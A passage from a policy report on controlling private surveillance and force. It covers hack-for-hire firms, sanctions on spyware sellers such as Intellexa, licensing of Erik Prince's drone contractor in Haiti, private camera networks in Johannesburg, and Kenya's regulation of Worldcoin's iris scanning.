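In June 2020 Citizen Lab linked BellTroX, a small company in Delhi, to a hacking campaign against thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. The targets included lawyers, journalists, campaigners and investors. Reuters reported in 2022 that Indian hackers had tried to steal documents from one side or the other in 35 court cases since 2013. In 2023 it traced much of the industry to Appin, an Indian company that began by training people in computer security. Most of these attacks used emails that tricked targets into entering their passwords.

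Export rules hardly apply to Indian firms that hack for clients abroad. A licence is for a product that crosses a border, but these firms only receive instructions and send back stolen documents. Controls on "technical assistance" cover training and advice about listed products, and a fake login page is not a listed product. India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that is of little use here because the arrangement deals with export controls. India also has a law against hacking, but its police have seldom pursued these firms.

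Since 2015, Germany has controlled technical support for surveillance tools that have already been exported, which could cover some services. Swiss law requires companies that provide security services abroad to notify the government, and Bromley and Maletta think it could apply to hacking, especially for a foreign state. Licensing the company rather than the product is the better approach, and the next section describes how it works with armed contractors. Licensing would still miss a firm that works from a country with no such law and does not want to register.

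Prosecutors have had more success against people who hire hackers than against the hackers themselves. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, hired Indian hackers for his clients. The targets included climate campaigners and critics of Wirecard, a German payments company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal. American agents arrested him in 2019 when he travelled to Florida. He had earned more than $4.8 million from the work, and in 2023 a New York court sentenced him to 80 months in prison. The United States indicted BellTroX's director in 2015 over an earlier scheme but still had not caught him five years later.

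The difference arises mostly because hackers can stay at home, while investigators and their clients often travel, bank and litigate in countries with working courts. A lawyer who receives an opponent's stolen emails can lose the case and the right to practise. Courts could apply this pressure more often by asking where such documents came from.

The accused can also use weak or slow courts against those who expose them. In December 2023 a Delhi court ordered Reuters to take down its investigation of Appin at the request of a group representing the company's training centres. Reuters could not restore it until October 2024, when the court lifted the order.

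### American sanctions on Intellexa

The United States has punished spyware companies in two ways. The Commerce Department puts them on its Entity List, which means anyone exporting American technology to them needs a licence that the government can refuse. It listed NSO Group and Candiru in November 2021 and four Intellexa companies in July 2023. Treasury sanctions are harsher because they freeze the target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Many foreign banks also close the target's accounts to protect their own American business.

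In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies. In September it added five more people, including Felix Bitzios and Merom Harpaz, and another company. The Treasury accused the group of helping to develop and sell spyware that customers had used against Americans.

The Predator spyware survived sanctions. Recorded Future, an American security company, saw activity on Predator's servers fall after the first sanctions and recover by September 2024. More than a year after the sanctions began, the human rights lawyer in Balochistan mentioned earlier received a Predator link. The Express Tribune's *Israeli spyware targets Pakistani human rights lawyer* concludes from leaked Intellexa files that the group kept operating with little disruption. That conclusion may be too strong, because outsiders can see that the spyware still works but not how many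 customers have left.

Intellexa's structure made it harder to sanction, because the US Treasury can list only the companies it has found. Its companies in Greece, Ireland, Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands owned one another, and some gave a vacant lot in Limassol as their address.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou, Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi from its sanctions list but kept Dilian on it. A Treasury official told reporters that the three had shown they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Removing people who leave is sensible, since a permanent sanction gives them no reason to go. But the Treasury published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether these three had left.

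### The Greek trial

Two months later a court in Athens convicted Hamou, Dilian, Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose security firm had bought Predator, of breaching the secrecy of telephone communications and illegally accessing information systems. Each received eight years in prison, suspended pending appeal. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports the verdict in *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. Hamou's conviction does not contradict the Treasury's decision, because the court judged her past conduct.

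The verdict shows that a court can hold sellers personally responsible for what happens to a victim's phone. That should deter them more than a fine, because executives can pass the cost of a fine on to investors but must serve a prison sentence themselves. But the verdict came nearly four years after the scandal began in April 2022, when reporters revealed that someone had infected the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek business journalist. The government's inquiries had achieved little, so the case relied heavily on journalists and on victims who had their phones examined.

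The trial did not resolve whether Greek officials ordered the hacking. Greece's intelligence service has admitted wiretapping some of the people whose phones received Predator links, but the government denies using Predator, and no official has been convicted of ordering the hacking. The charges also did not include an export offence, so the verdict did not address any exports to Khartoum.

In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former executives of FinFisher, a Munich spyware group, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. A licence requirement makes such a case simpler, because the prosecutor has to prove that a sale took place without permission, but not what the buyer did with the product.

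### The Pall Mall Process

In 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on the trade in hacking tools and services. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice in which governments promise to weigh the risk of repression before licensing an export, and to license it only for a named end user and a lawful purpose. The code doesn't define its scope precisely, though British and French officials have said it covers spyware, exploits and hackers for hire.

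By March 2026 the code had 27 supporters, including the United States, Italy and Greece. Ghana was the only African supporter. Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates were not among them. Of the 43 spyware makers SIPRI counted, 18 are based in those three countries and 15 in the supporting countries.

The code has no inspectors or penalties, so it can't force a reluctant government to refuse a sale. It could still help governments that want to block sales if supporters told each other about refusals. A company that Germany had turned down would then find it harder to get the same sale approved in Hungary. EU members already share this information with each other, and the code could extend the practice to Britain, Japan and others, but its supporters have not yet committed to this.

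### Does blacklisting work if the trade keeps growing?

Many researchers conclude that the spyware trade grows whatever governments do, but two counts of the trade can overstate its growth. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial hacking tools over the previous decade, a total that still includes a country that bought once in 2014. The Atlantic Council's list of companies, investors and people in the trade grew from 435 in 2024 to about 560 a year later, partly because of better searching.

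Estimates of the trade's value are unreliable. The New Yorker put it at $12 billion in 2022. A leaked Intellexa proposal from that year offered a system that could follow ten phones at once for $8 million. If 80 governments each bought two such systems every year, they would spend about $1.3 billion, so the $12 billion figure must either include a much wider range of surveillance products or be wrong. Intellexa's Irish holding company declared sales of $35.6 million in its latest accounts, while two people who knew its finances put the total at nearly $200 million over three years. With even one company's sales this uncertain, nobody can say with confidence how fast the whole trade is growing.

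There is better evidence that governments have hurt particular companies. Investors valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019. After the United States listed it in 2021, the company struggled to pay its debts and cut staff, and in 2025 an American group reportedly bought control for tens of millions of dollars. WhatsApp's lawsuit and a worldwide scandal also contributed to NSO's decline. But the company lobbied hard to get off the list, which suggests the listing did harm. The American government turned it down in May 2025.

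Licensing authorities and prosecutors have done similar damage. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, after a leak exposed its customers. The company declined, and a new owner bought it for one euro in 2019. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 after prosecutors froze its accounts. Israel licenses its spyware companies' exports, and in November 2021 it reportedly cut the list of countries they could sell to from 102 to 37. Several smaller sellers later closed.

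Spyware products and the people who build them often outlast the company that sold them. Hacking Team's new owner renamed it Memento Labs, and in 2025 Memento's chief executive admitted that a government customer had been caught using the company's spyware. Candiru's spyware reached phones and computers through online advertisements three years after the company was blacklisted. When one seller closes, its engineers can join another, and a government with $8 million to spend can usually find a new supplier.

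Blacklisting works best on a company like NSO, which wanted American customers, lenders and investors. It works less well on Intellexa, which hid its ownership and sold mostly in the Middle East and Africa, and hardly at all on a hacking firm in Delhi that needs only laptops and a list of email addresses. It probably makes most buyers wait longer and pay more. That may protect some journalists for a few months, and it may put the best tools out of reach of a small security firm or a poor militia. Such buyers can still buy stolen passwords, which no export licence covers.

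## Licensing a contractor who works abroad: armed drones in Haiti

A government can license a service as well as a product. American law forbids citizens and companies to sell military help to a foreign client without the State Department's permission, so it also applies to people who leave the country to fight. Haiti is a hard test of that power because its government is both the local regulator and the client of an American company that has flown explosive drones over the capital since 2025.

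### The task force and its contractor

Gangs held most of Port-au-Prince when Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up an anti-gang task force in 2025. It worked out of his office (Charles, 2025, *Senators demand answers from Trump administration on ‘contradictory’ Haiti policies*). Police and army officers serve in it with foreign contractors, but it is outside the normal oversight of the national police (IntelliNews, 2026, *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*). The UN human rights office dates the task force's first operation to 1 March 2025.

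The contractor is Vectus Global, led by Erik Prince. He founded Blackwater, whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. The New York Times reported the deal in May 2025. In June, the head of Haiti's transitional council confirmed that a contract existed but would not describe it.

In January 2026, the Miami Herald's *Drones, heavy guns and fragile gains* reported a one-year, $50 million contract and a staff of 129. Other accounts put the staff at nearly 200. The staff work with explosive drones, surveillance drones and helicopters. The company was still working 21 months after the first operation, so the contract must have been extended, on terms that neither side has published.

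Henry Wooster, the senior American diplomat in Haiti, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export its services, according to Reuters (2026).

### Who flies the drones

People fly these drones by hand. The pilot wears closed goggles and watches the drone's camera feed until the explosion, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The aircraft are small quadcopters that can follow a person between buildings. Published accounts mention no software that chooses a target or steers the final approach.

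The case is still relevant to AI-guided drones, because somebody has to decide whom to strike and the same licence could cover either kind of aircraft. Guidance software would mainly change how many people the campaign needs. Flying by hand takes weeks of practice, so Haiti depends on a foreign crew, and whoever can send that crew home can stop most of the flights. If software flew the final approach, Haitian police could take over after much less training. Withdrawing the licence would then ground few drones, because the software would already be in Haiti.

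Responsibility would also be harder to assign if software tracked the target. When a hand-flown drone hits a child, an investigator can ask the pilot what was on the screen. But if a tracking program shifts from a gunman to a bystander, the pilot, the commander and the programmer can each blame another. Requiring crews to keep video of every flight would help in both cases.

### Counting the dead

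Human Rights Watch published the most detailed count in March 2026. It covers 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, which killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead include 17 children and 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members. Researchers combined data from several sources with interviews of doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders. They also analysed seven videos and placed four in Port-au-Prince, according to WTOP. Attacks roughly doubled, from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January.

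These figures work out at nearly nine deaths per operation, but an operation probably involves several drones. Il Post finds the number high because it treats each operation as one drone, and a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one person. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) counts more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026. If only half of those strikes happened before late January, each operation would have used about seven drones, and each drone would have killed slightly more than one person.

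Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* reproduces the UN human rights office's count of 60 people without gang ties killed up to 15 January 2026. Human Rights Watch's total for children and unaffiliated adults is also 60, though the UN includes deaths from helicopter fire and counts 13 children. The two organisations probably share some sources, so the match is weaker confirmation than two independent counts would be.

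The classification of the other 1,183 dead is less certain. UNICEF estimates that children make up 30 to 50 percent of gang members. If the strikes had killed gang members at random, at least 350 of those dead would have been under 18, yet the count includes only 17 children. Either the pilots mostly hit adults, or the sources record children in gangs as gang members and not as children. Settling this would require examining each death.

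Death tolls conflict even for single strikes. On 20 September 2025, drones hit the Simon Pelé neighbourhood while a gang leader was giving presents to children. Human Rights Watch (2026) located the site on a satellite image. Reports of the number killed range from nine to 15, including three to nine children.

Whether the strikes were lawful depends partly on which law applies. Police may kill only to stop a grave and immediate threat to life, and Human Rights Watch says the people in its videos posed no such threat. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are not shooting, though they must limit harm to civilians. American officials speak of urban warfare in Haiti, which suggests the looser armed-conflict standard. The UN human rights chief called the strikes disproportionate and likely unlawful.

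Between January and March 2026, drones killed or injured 69 residents with no gang ties, five of them children, according to the UN's Haiti office. Security operations of all kinds killed 1,149 people in those three months, according to UN data reported by Common Dreams. By early October, the UN had counted 5,700 people killed or injured during the year, more than half of them in connection with security operations.

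### What the drones gained

The task force's defenders point first to gains by the police. Gangs destroyed 25 armoured police vehicles in the months before the new tactics, and officials told the Miami Herald in January that none had been lost since. Police had also retaken a telecommunications tower, and traffic briefly returned to a main street in the centre. Charles reports in *'We have full-scale urban warfare going on'* that Wooster told senators Haiti would be much closer to state collapse without Prince's company.

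Observers with less at stake partly agree. The UN said in September 2026 that security operations had helped halt the gangs' expansion in the capital and had cleared some areas. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones helped police take a checkpoint on a mountain near Kenscoff, a district where gangs had killed 164 civilians in July and August. He doubts the police have enough people to hold the ground they have recently won.

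It is hard to say how much of this the drones achieved. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) also credits new police equipment, better coordination and fighting among the gangs. It found that, as of March, security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory. Gang leaders dug shelters, surrounded themselves with civilians and moved to other districts, and none of the main leaders had died or gone to jail.

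Prince says that wars are won by removing large numbers of enemy fighters, but Haiti's gangs appear able to replace the fighters they lose. The police chief, Vladimir Paraison, told reporters, "If 20 die today, we know that 100 will be ready tomorrow." Gangs pay some attackers as little as $1.15 a day, and their recruitment of children roughly tripled in 2025.

### El Salvador's own drones

In October 2026 a second foreign force arrived with explosive drones. President Nayib Bukele sent 2,500 troops after four Salvadoran soldiers went missing on 18 October following an attack deep in gang territory. Haiti's cabinet approved a cooperation agreement on 17 November, after the troops had landed, as thousands of Haitians marched in support of them (AFP, *Haiti formalizes security agreement with El Salvador following troop deployment*, 2026). The agreement and the operation's costs remain secret,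 according to El Faro's *Three Salvadoran Soldiers Killed in Haiti in Opaque Operation Outside U.N. Framework* (2026).

Three of the soldiers died on 20 November when a grenade on one of their drones exploded. Bukele said the drone's battery was running out over an area where it could not crash safely, so one corporal held it up while another tried to disarm it. He also alleged that unnamed contractors had retreated during an earlier operation (Coto, 2026, *El Salvador’s leader Bukele reveals how 3 Salvadoran soldiers died fighting gangs*).

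By early December drone strikes had slowed, because gangs had left some central neighbourhoods that were frequent targets. Even so, the Salvadorans' arrival weakens the American licence as a means of control. Until October, Haiti had no obvious replacement for Prince's pilots. If the State Department grounded Vectus now, Fils-Aimé would still have an ally that has its own drones and needs no American licence to send its soldiers.

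### Haitian courts and police inspectors

A Haitian judge or police inspector could in principle have ordered the strikes to stop, but there is no sign that either tried. In February 2026 the UN's Haiti office said it had no indication that anyone was investigating the deaths and injuries.

The officials who would have to act are too closely involved in the campaign. Fils-Aimé, whose office created the task force, has headed Haiti's sole executive authority since 7 February. Paraison oversaw the task force before he became police chief in August 2025, so an inspection would examine his own former command. A new decree also gives a special court exclusive jurisdiction over senior officials, under a procedure so complex that the UN experts consider prosecution virtually impossible.

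Prosecutors have struggled even where the government wants results. They have released 23 of the 36 people implicated in a case about gang members who allegedly acquired drones in the Dominican Republic. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that gangs were widely using drones.

### The American export licence

Under American export law, a defence service includes training foreign forces and helping them to use weapons. The State Department can attach conditions to its permission, and can suspend or revoke that permission. An American who continues without permission risks up to 20 years in prison. Prince could not avoid the rule by registering a company elsewhere.

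Apart from the Haitian government, the State Department was therefore best placed to stop the strikes. It could also have limited them, for example by forbidding attacks on gatherings or requiring a report on every civilian death. The department has not published the licence, its date or any conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gave permission before the first operation in March 2025. That July, however, Charles wrote that the department had until recently been reluctant to approve military contractors in Haiti.

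Nine senators argued in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) that if Vectus had a licence, the approval seemed inconsistent with the president's own policy, which tells officials to weigh the risk of human rights abuse. If it had none, they argued, the company might be breaking the law. The law at that time also required the department to notify Congress before licensing a contract worth $50 million or more, and this contract was reportedly worth $50 million.

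The department seems to have treated the licence only as permission. One of its officials told Reuters that the United States had no oversight of the group's operations, and that Americans working for a foreign government's contractor did not have to disclose what they did. Wooster told senators that Haiti had chosen the firm and paid it from its own revenue. Haiti did hire Vectus, but Americans could not have operated the drones without Washington's consent.

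The US government has since moved closer to the company. At a House hearing in July 2026, officials defended a Pentagon plan to "formalize" coordination between the task force, Vectus and the UN-backed force in Haiti. One official said the strikes had become more discriminating. If that is true, the department would have little to lose by publishing the evidence.

A separate American rule, the Leahy Law, bars security aid to foreign units that face credible accusations of gross abuses. It does not apply directly to contractors, but it could apply to the Haitian police who work with them, since the United States supports police training. The senators asked whether anyone had vetted those units.

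### The contract

A contract can restrain a contractor more precisely than a licence, because the client sees the work. It could require the contractor to have a second person approve each strike, observe targets for a period before attacking, and give all video to a judge. It could also reduce the contractor's fee for each unexplained civilian death. A source close to the task force told the Miami Herald that crews issue warnings and watch a target extensively before striking, but did not say whether the contract requires this.

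Fils-Aimé's government could have changed the terms when the first year ended, but it had little reason to, since it wanted more strikes and was getting them. In January 2026, Haiti's Superior Court of Auditors was reviewing a different security deal, for private companies at the country's borders. A similar review of the drone contract would at least have let one body outside the prime minister's office read it. Whether one took place is not public.

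### The UN-backed force and the arms embargo

The Security Council approved a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,500 people in September 2025, according to CSIS's *The United States Votes to Establish a Haiti Gang Suppression Force*. The force does not command the task force that carries out drone strikes, so it can't stop them. The Gang Suppression Force's spokesman says it uses drones only for surveillance.

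It can withhold operational support from Haitian forces until they adopt safeguards, as Human Rights Watch has asked it to do, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. There is no public sign that it has done so. In a June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), seven senators wrote that Vectus's work was not coordinated with the force but that Haitians could easily confuse the two. The Pentagon's plan would coordinate their work but make them even easier to confuse.

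The UN arms embargo on Haiti, which the Security Council renewed in October 2025, has not stopped the contractors. UN experts have called their position a grey area. The Council could put the company on its sanctions list, but the United States, which licensed it, could veto that.

The UN's Haiti office publishes casualty counts every quarter, and most public knowledge of the campaign depends on those reports. The office could also keep a list of hospitals and aid sites for every armed force in the city to use. Some aid groups already give police their coordinates, yet the UN experts heard that explosive drones had struck near aid workers because the various forces had failed to coordinate.

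### Codes for private security companies

Two international texts deal with companies like Vectus. The Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross produced with a group of governments in 2008, restates the legal duties of the state that hires a contractor, the state where the contractor works and the contractor's home state. It creates no new obligations and sets up no court. Companies that sign the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, from 2010, promise that their staff will fire on people only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or an especially grave crime that threatens life.

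If that promise covered explosive drones as well as firearms, it would rule out most of what Human Rights Watch described in the videos. An association in Geneva certifies and monitors member companies, hears complaints and can expel members. But expulsion doesn't stop a company from flying drones, and the threat of it has no effect on companies that never join.

The code works when clients insist on it. The State Department requires membership from companies that guard its diplomats, and it could write the same requirement into an export licence. Whether it did so for Vectus is not public. Prince presents Haiti as a model for other failing states, so he has future customers to consider, but a government in similar trouble may care more about the police vehicles than the code.

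Switzerland goes further. Its companies must notify the government of security work abroad and, since 2015, join the code, and the law forbids them to take a direct part in hostilities in an armed conflict. This ban, like the one on unlicensed exports, makes a prosecutor's case simpler, but it would have deprived Haiti's police of air support while gangs were burning police vehicles. In a case like this, a better rule would probably be a licence that requires the company to keep its video, report civilian deaths and admit an outside investigator, provided the State Department were willing to revoke it.

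## Local permits, regulators and courts: cameras in South Africa and iris scans in Kenya

In Haiti no judge or inspector tried to restrain the drone contractor. Courts in South Africa and Kenya rule against powerful parties fairly often, and officials in both countries have tried to stop a private company from recording the public. Johannesburg's roads agency refused permits for a network of street cameras in 2020 and lost in court. A Kenyan judge ordered the company behind the cryptocurrency Worldcoin to delete the iris data it had collected from Kenyans, and more than eight months later the regulator announced that the company had done so.

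### How Vumacam's cameras work

Vumacam, a South African company that launched its network in February 2019, puts high-definition cameras on poles beside public roads and rents out the video. Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review investigation, counted more than 6,600 cameras, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. Most subscribers are private security companies, which guard homes, schools and businesses. Police forces can also subscribe. Private subscribers must be registered with the security industry's regulator.

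In 2019 Vumacam charged 730 rand (about $50) a month for each camera. By 2022 the neighbouring suburbs of Craighall and Craighall Park had 159 cameras between them. At the 2019 price, renting all of them would have cost a security company about 116,000 rand a month, or 58 rand per household if 2,000 households shared the cost. Vumacam at first put cameras only where it could find paying customers, so rich suburbs got them and most of Soweto, a large and mostly Black township, did not. In 2022 it planned to switch to a flat fee for the whole network, which would let it put up poles anywhere.

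Subscribers watch the video through Vumacam's software, which shows a camera's picture when a program raises an alert. One program reads number plates and compares them with lists of wanted vehicles. The police keep one list, and subscribers share another. Vumacam says it deletes a plate from the shared list after 48 hours if nobody has supplied a police case number. Each subscriber can also keep a private list that isn't subject to this rule, so a security company could follow a business rival's car around the city.

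A program called iSentry processes 100 hours of video from a camera to establish what normally happens in its view, then flags anything unusual. When reporters visited a control room, it had flagged a man for running, a woman for standing in a hall and texting, and another woman for walking too close to a car. The operator dismissed all three alerts, but a less careful one could have sent guards.

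Vumacam credits its cameras with helping to stop 97 vehicles and arrest 85 people in one Johannesburg business district in seven months, but says it does not know how many were convicted. *Vumacam helps recover hijacked vehicle in Alexandra* (Davison, 2026) describes a more recent success, in which a driver stuck in traffic filmed a hijacking and security teams used the camera network to find the car. Such cases are real benefits in a country with so much violent crime, but they do not show whether crime fell. The resident who oversaw the Craighall installations admitted that a fall would be hard to prove.

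The state has become a Vumacam customer. In February 2024 the government of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, announced a partnership that gave it access to over 6,000 Vumacam cameras. In September 2026 it opened its camera network to detectives investigating the deaths of nine women, according to ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026). Using the cameras to investigate crimes gives the government less reason to restrict them.

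### Who is using face recognition

Vumacam told the reporters in 2022 that it did not use face recognition and would not consider it until the law regulated it adequately. NEC XON, the South African arm of the Japanese face recognition company NEC, said the two companies had once held tentative talks about adding it. But *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in South Africa* (Turner and Khan, 2024), a study for the Legal Resources Centre, a human rights law clinic, cites press reports that the nearly 7,000 cameras in the Gauteng partnership have face recognition. Vumacam may have changed its policy, but it seems more likely that the press mistook high-resolution cameras and number-plate readers for face recognition, because the successes Vumacam advertises involve cars. Nobody can tell by looking at the cameras, because the software runs elsewhere.

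Other companies use face recognition openly. In 2022 Bidvest Protea Coin, a large security company, was working with NEC XON on a system that searched for 48,000 suspects, wanted for crimes from rhino poaching to stealing batteries from phone masts. The two companies hoped to share it with banks, government and other security firms. At the earlier example's error rate of one false match in 100,000 comparisons, a site with 1,000 visitors a day would get 480 false alarms a day. Bidvest also has a tool called Scarface that looks for known illegal miners. Turner and Khan point out that the company has not explained where it gets the faces or what it does about false matches.

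A list of faces made for one purpose can easily be used for another. During student protests over fees in 2016, NEC XON collected protesters' faces from WhatsApp and social media and compared them with universities' student ID photographs. The company said it wanted to find out whether the protesters were students, and that most were not.

By 2026 a shop or housing estate could buy face recognition without going through a large security company. ITWeb's *From security to strategy* (2026), a press release from the local company FaceCamAlert, offers face matching to retailers and property managers. ATG, a supplier quoted by MyBroadband, says many estates already use plate readers and even face recognition. There is no public count of these systems. Some suppliers also see little of how customers use them. MyBroadband's *New security tool that helps South Africans to detect criminals* (2026)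 describes a device from AVLytics that adds AI detection to old cameras and processes the video on site because internet connections are slow and expensive. AVLytics sells detection of people and events. If face recognition ran on site in the same way, the supplier would have no stream of images to check and no hosted service to switch off.

The police want face recognition too. Burt (2026) reports in *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras* that the state's IT agency is seeking a supplier. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* that no law governs police use of the technology.

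### The fight over street permits

Vumacam needs permission to dig up a pavement and put up a pole. Johannesburg's by-laws forbid anyone to put "a rope, wire or pole" on or over a public road without the city's consent. The Johannesburg Roads Agency gives that consent in a permit called a wayleave, which the by-laws define as approval to work in the strip of land beside the road. Under the by-laws, the agency "will" grant the permit if the application meets the listed requirements.

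The agency granted Vumacam 64 wayleaves between October 2019 and March 2020 (de Gouveia and Robertson, 2020, *Vumacam (Pty) Ltd v Johannesburg Roads Agency and Others*). It also kept adding and changing requirements, and 29 applications were waiting when its wayleave office closed for the Covid lockdown. On 9 June 2020 it wrote to tell Vumacam and others that it was suspending all camera applications until further notice.

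Vumacam asked the High Court only to make the agency process its applications. The agency replied that Vumacam wanted to "spy" on innocent people and sell the footage, and that it could refuse to process applications until the law regulated public cameras. The Right2Know Campaign, a civil liberties group, and the privacy activist Gavin Borrageiro joined as friends of the court, outsiders who may offer arguments. They wanted public consultation before any decision and asked the judge to revoke the permits already granted.

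Judge Vally ruled for Vumacam on 20 August 2020. He held that an administrative body has only the powers the law gives it, and that the by-laws let the agency refuse an application for failing to meet their requirements, but not for endangering privacy. The agency asked him to read into the by-laws a duty to get approval for collecting personal data. He found no basis for that, and noted that neither the agency nor its allies could name an office that would give such approval. He also held that the agency was not entitled to suspend its duties on the ground that it thought the law inadequate.

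In its evidence, the agency's acting head had conceded that the agency had no legal power to grant permits for cameras, although it had granted 64, according to The Citizen's *Vumacam not empowered to approve Jozi's CCTVs, argues JRA boss*. This weakened the agency's case, since without power over cameras it could hardly refuse a pole because of the camera on it.

The agency then missed the seven-day deadline for deciding the applications, and Vumacam asked the court to hold it in contempt. The agency sought leave to appeal, arguing among other things that it had already considered and rejected the applications. The judge replied that, if so, the agency only had to confirm this and had nothing to appeal (de Gouveia, 2020, *Vumacam prevails over JRA once again*). He refused leave to appeal and ordered the agency to comply at once, even if it tried a higher court. Vumacam had promised to pay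 for removing the poles if it eventually lost.

The judge did not decide whether the cameras violate privacy, because Vumacam's case did not raise that question. Turner and Khan found that no civil society group had taken the privacy question to court by August 2024.

A street permit, or wayleave, would have been a weak privacy control even if the agency had won. It applies once, to the digging, and does not limit the software that a company later runs on the video. Vumacam's platform lets outside developers add programs, and adding face recognition would not require a new wayleave. Cameras inside a mall or on a private wall need no wayleave. A refusal could still have slowed the network's growth, which is why Vumacam told the court that a long appeal might ruin the company.

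### A by-law that lasted less than a year

In February 2025 the city passed a by-law on private cameras with a view of public places, the kind of law that its roads agency had lacked. Owners had to register their cameras with the city's police and pay annual fees, according to ProtectionWeb's *City of Joburg abandons CCTV bylaw* (2025). The by-law also gave the police access to the footage, according to *Joburg under fire over CCTV by-law* (Ndlovu, 2025).

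Vumacam at first thought the by-law a move in the right direction, but by April called it "a step backwards" and unlawful, African Reviewer (2025) reports. OUTA, a group that campaigns against the abuse of taxes, sued in June, as did the South African Property Owners Association and the campaign group AfriForum. The city announced in August that it would repeal the by-law, and the council had done so by mid-December.

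The by-law treated a family with one camera over its gate much like a company with 5,000, so both opposed it. Opponents could call it a tax on people who protect themselves, and they had the money to sue. A rule for anyone operating more than, say, 100 cameras facing public roads would have covered Vumacam and very few households. It could have required a public register and limited private lists of number plates, without giving the police more footage.

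### Two regulators and a draft code

South Africa's data protection authority, the Information Regulator, enforces the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). Parliament passed the act in 2013, but its main duties took effect only on 1 July 2020, and companies then had a year to comply. When the roads agency argued that no law protected the public from cameras, the regulator's enforcement powers would not take effect for another year.

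The regulator can now investigate complaints, search premises with a warrant and order a company to stop. It can fine up to 10 million rand (roughly $600,000), usually only after a company has ignored an order. It imposed its first fine, 5 million rand, on the justice department in 2023. POPIA treats a face scan used for identification as sensitive, but its exemptions are broad. One covers any company that obtained biometric information "in accordance with the law", so a security company can argue that it may keep a database of suspects' faces. The act also requires companies that process information about criminal behaviour on behalf of others to get the regulator's approval first. This requirement seems to cover shared lists of suspects, but it depends on companies applying for approval.

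The regulator has too much to supervise. The Information Regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) records 1,727 reports of data breaches in 2024/25 and predicts 2,500 for the following year. About 2 percent of the 2 million registered private bodies had registered an information officer, the person responsible for compliance. So the regulator does not know whom to contact at most of the companies it supervises, or which of them scan faces. POPIA provides for a chairperson and four other members, but the regulator's 2026 notices name only three people in total.

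The Information Regulator's main response to face recognition is a draft code on gated access, meaning any place where a guard, camera or scanner controls who enters. Its *Code of Conduct on the Processing of Personal Information at Gated Accesses* (2026) appeared in the government gazette on 30 April. The regulator's research on cameras and complaints from the public had shown that some sites were using face recognition to identify visitors, and that cameras at entrances captured people's faces without their consent and sometimes without their knowledge. The code would bind every organisation that collects personal data at the gates of housing estates, social housing, offices, shopping centres and hotels, and would require extra safeguards for fingerprints and faces.

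The regulator extended the comment period to 29 May, citing "overwhelming interest" (Information Regulator, *Invitation for public comment on POPIA code of conduct for Gated Access*, 2026). In early July it was still considering the comments, according to Polity's *Protecting your visitors' personal data* (2026). If the code takes effect in this form, it should help a plumber who has to give a face scan to enter an estate, because he knows about the scan and can complain. It would not obviously help a person walking past one of Vumacam's poles on a public pavement, because the code covers gated access.

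The Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority can put pressure on security companies more simply, because none can legally operate without registering with it, and it can suspend or withdraw a registration. A company that lost its registration would also lose access to Vumacam's video. In 2022 the authority covered 11,372 companies and 564,540 working guards, about three times the staff of the national police. It seems to have no rules of its own on face recognition, and an industry representative quoted in Daily Investor's *South Africa* says its training standards include nothing on data protection. It could add a short requirement that registered companies report whether they use face recognition and where their lists of faces come from. A company that answered falsely would risk its registration, and the Information Regulator would get the list of users that it lacks.

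### Worldcoin comes to Nairobi

Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded in 2019, runs the Worldcoin project, renamed World in 2024. Its device, the Orb, is a metal ball with cameras that photograph a person's face and eyes. Software compares the person's iris code with those of everyone scanned before. If the code is new, the person gets a World ID, a digital proof of being a unique human. The company promotes World ID as a way to tell people from AI programs online.

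Kenyans who signed up for Worldcoin in 2023 received tokens worth 7,000 to 8,200 shillings (roughly $50 to $60). The lower figure is about a week's average income. Large crowds queued at Nairobi's main conference centre. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that over 350,000 people registered within a week, a quarter of the project's users worldwide.

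The regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, had known about the project for more than a year. High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) sets out its dealings with the company:

- In March 2022 the regulator discovered that the company was collecting sensitive data from Kenyans and sending it abroad.
- On 23 June 2022 it told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days, or until it could show a clear legal basis. The company stopped scanning but kept its app running.
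- On 14 September 2022 the company's lawyers wrote that their clients would go ahead. The next day the regulator issued a certificate registering the German arm of Tools for Humanity.
- On 18 April 2023 it registered the American parent as well.
- On 30 May 2023 it ordered both to stop collecting biometric data immediately. The mass sign-ups followed in July.

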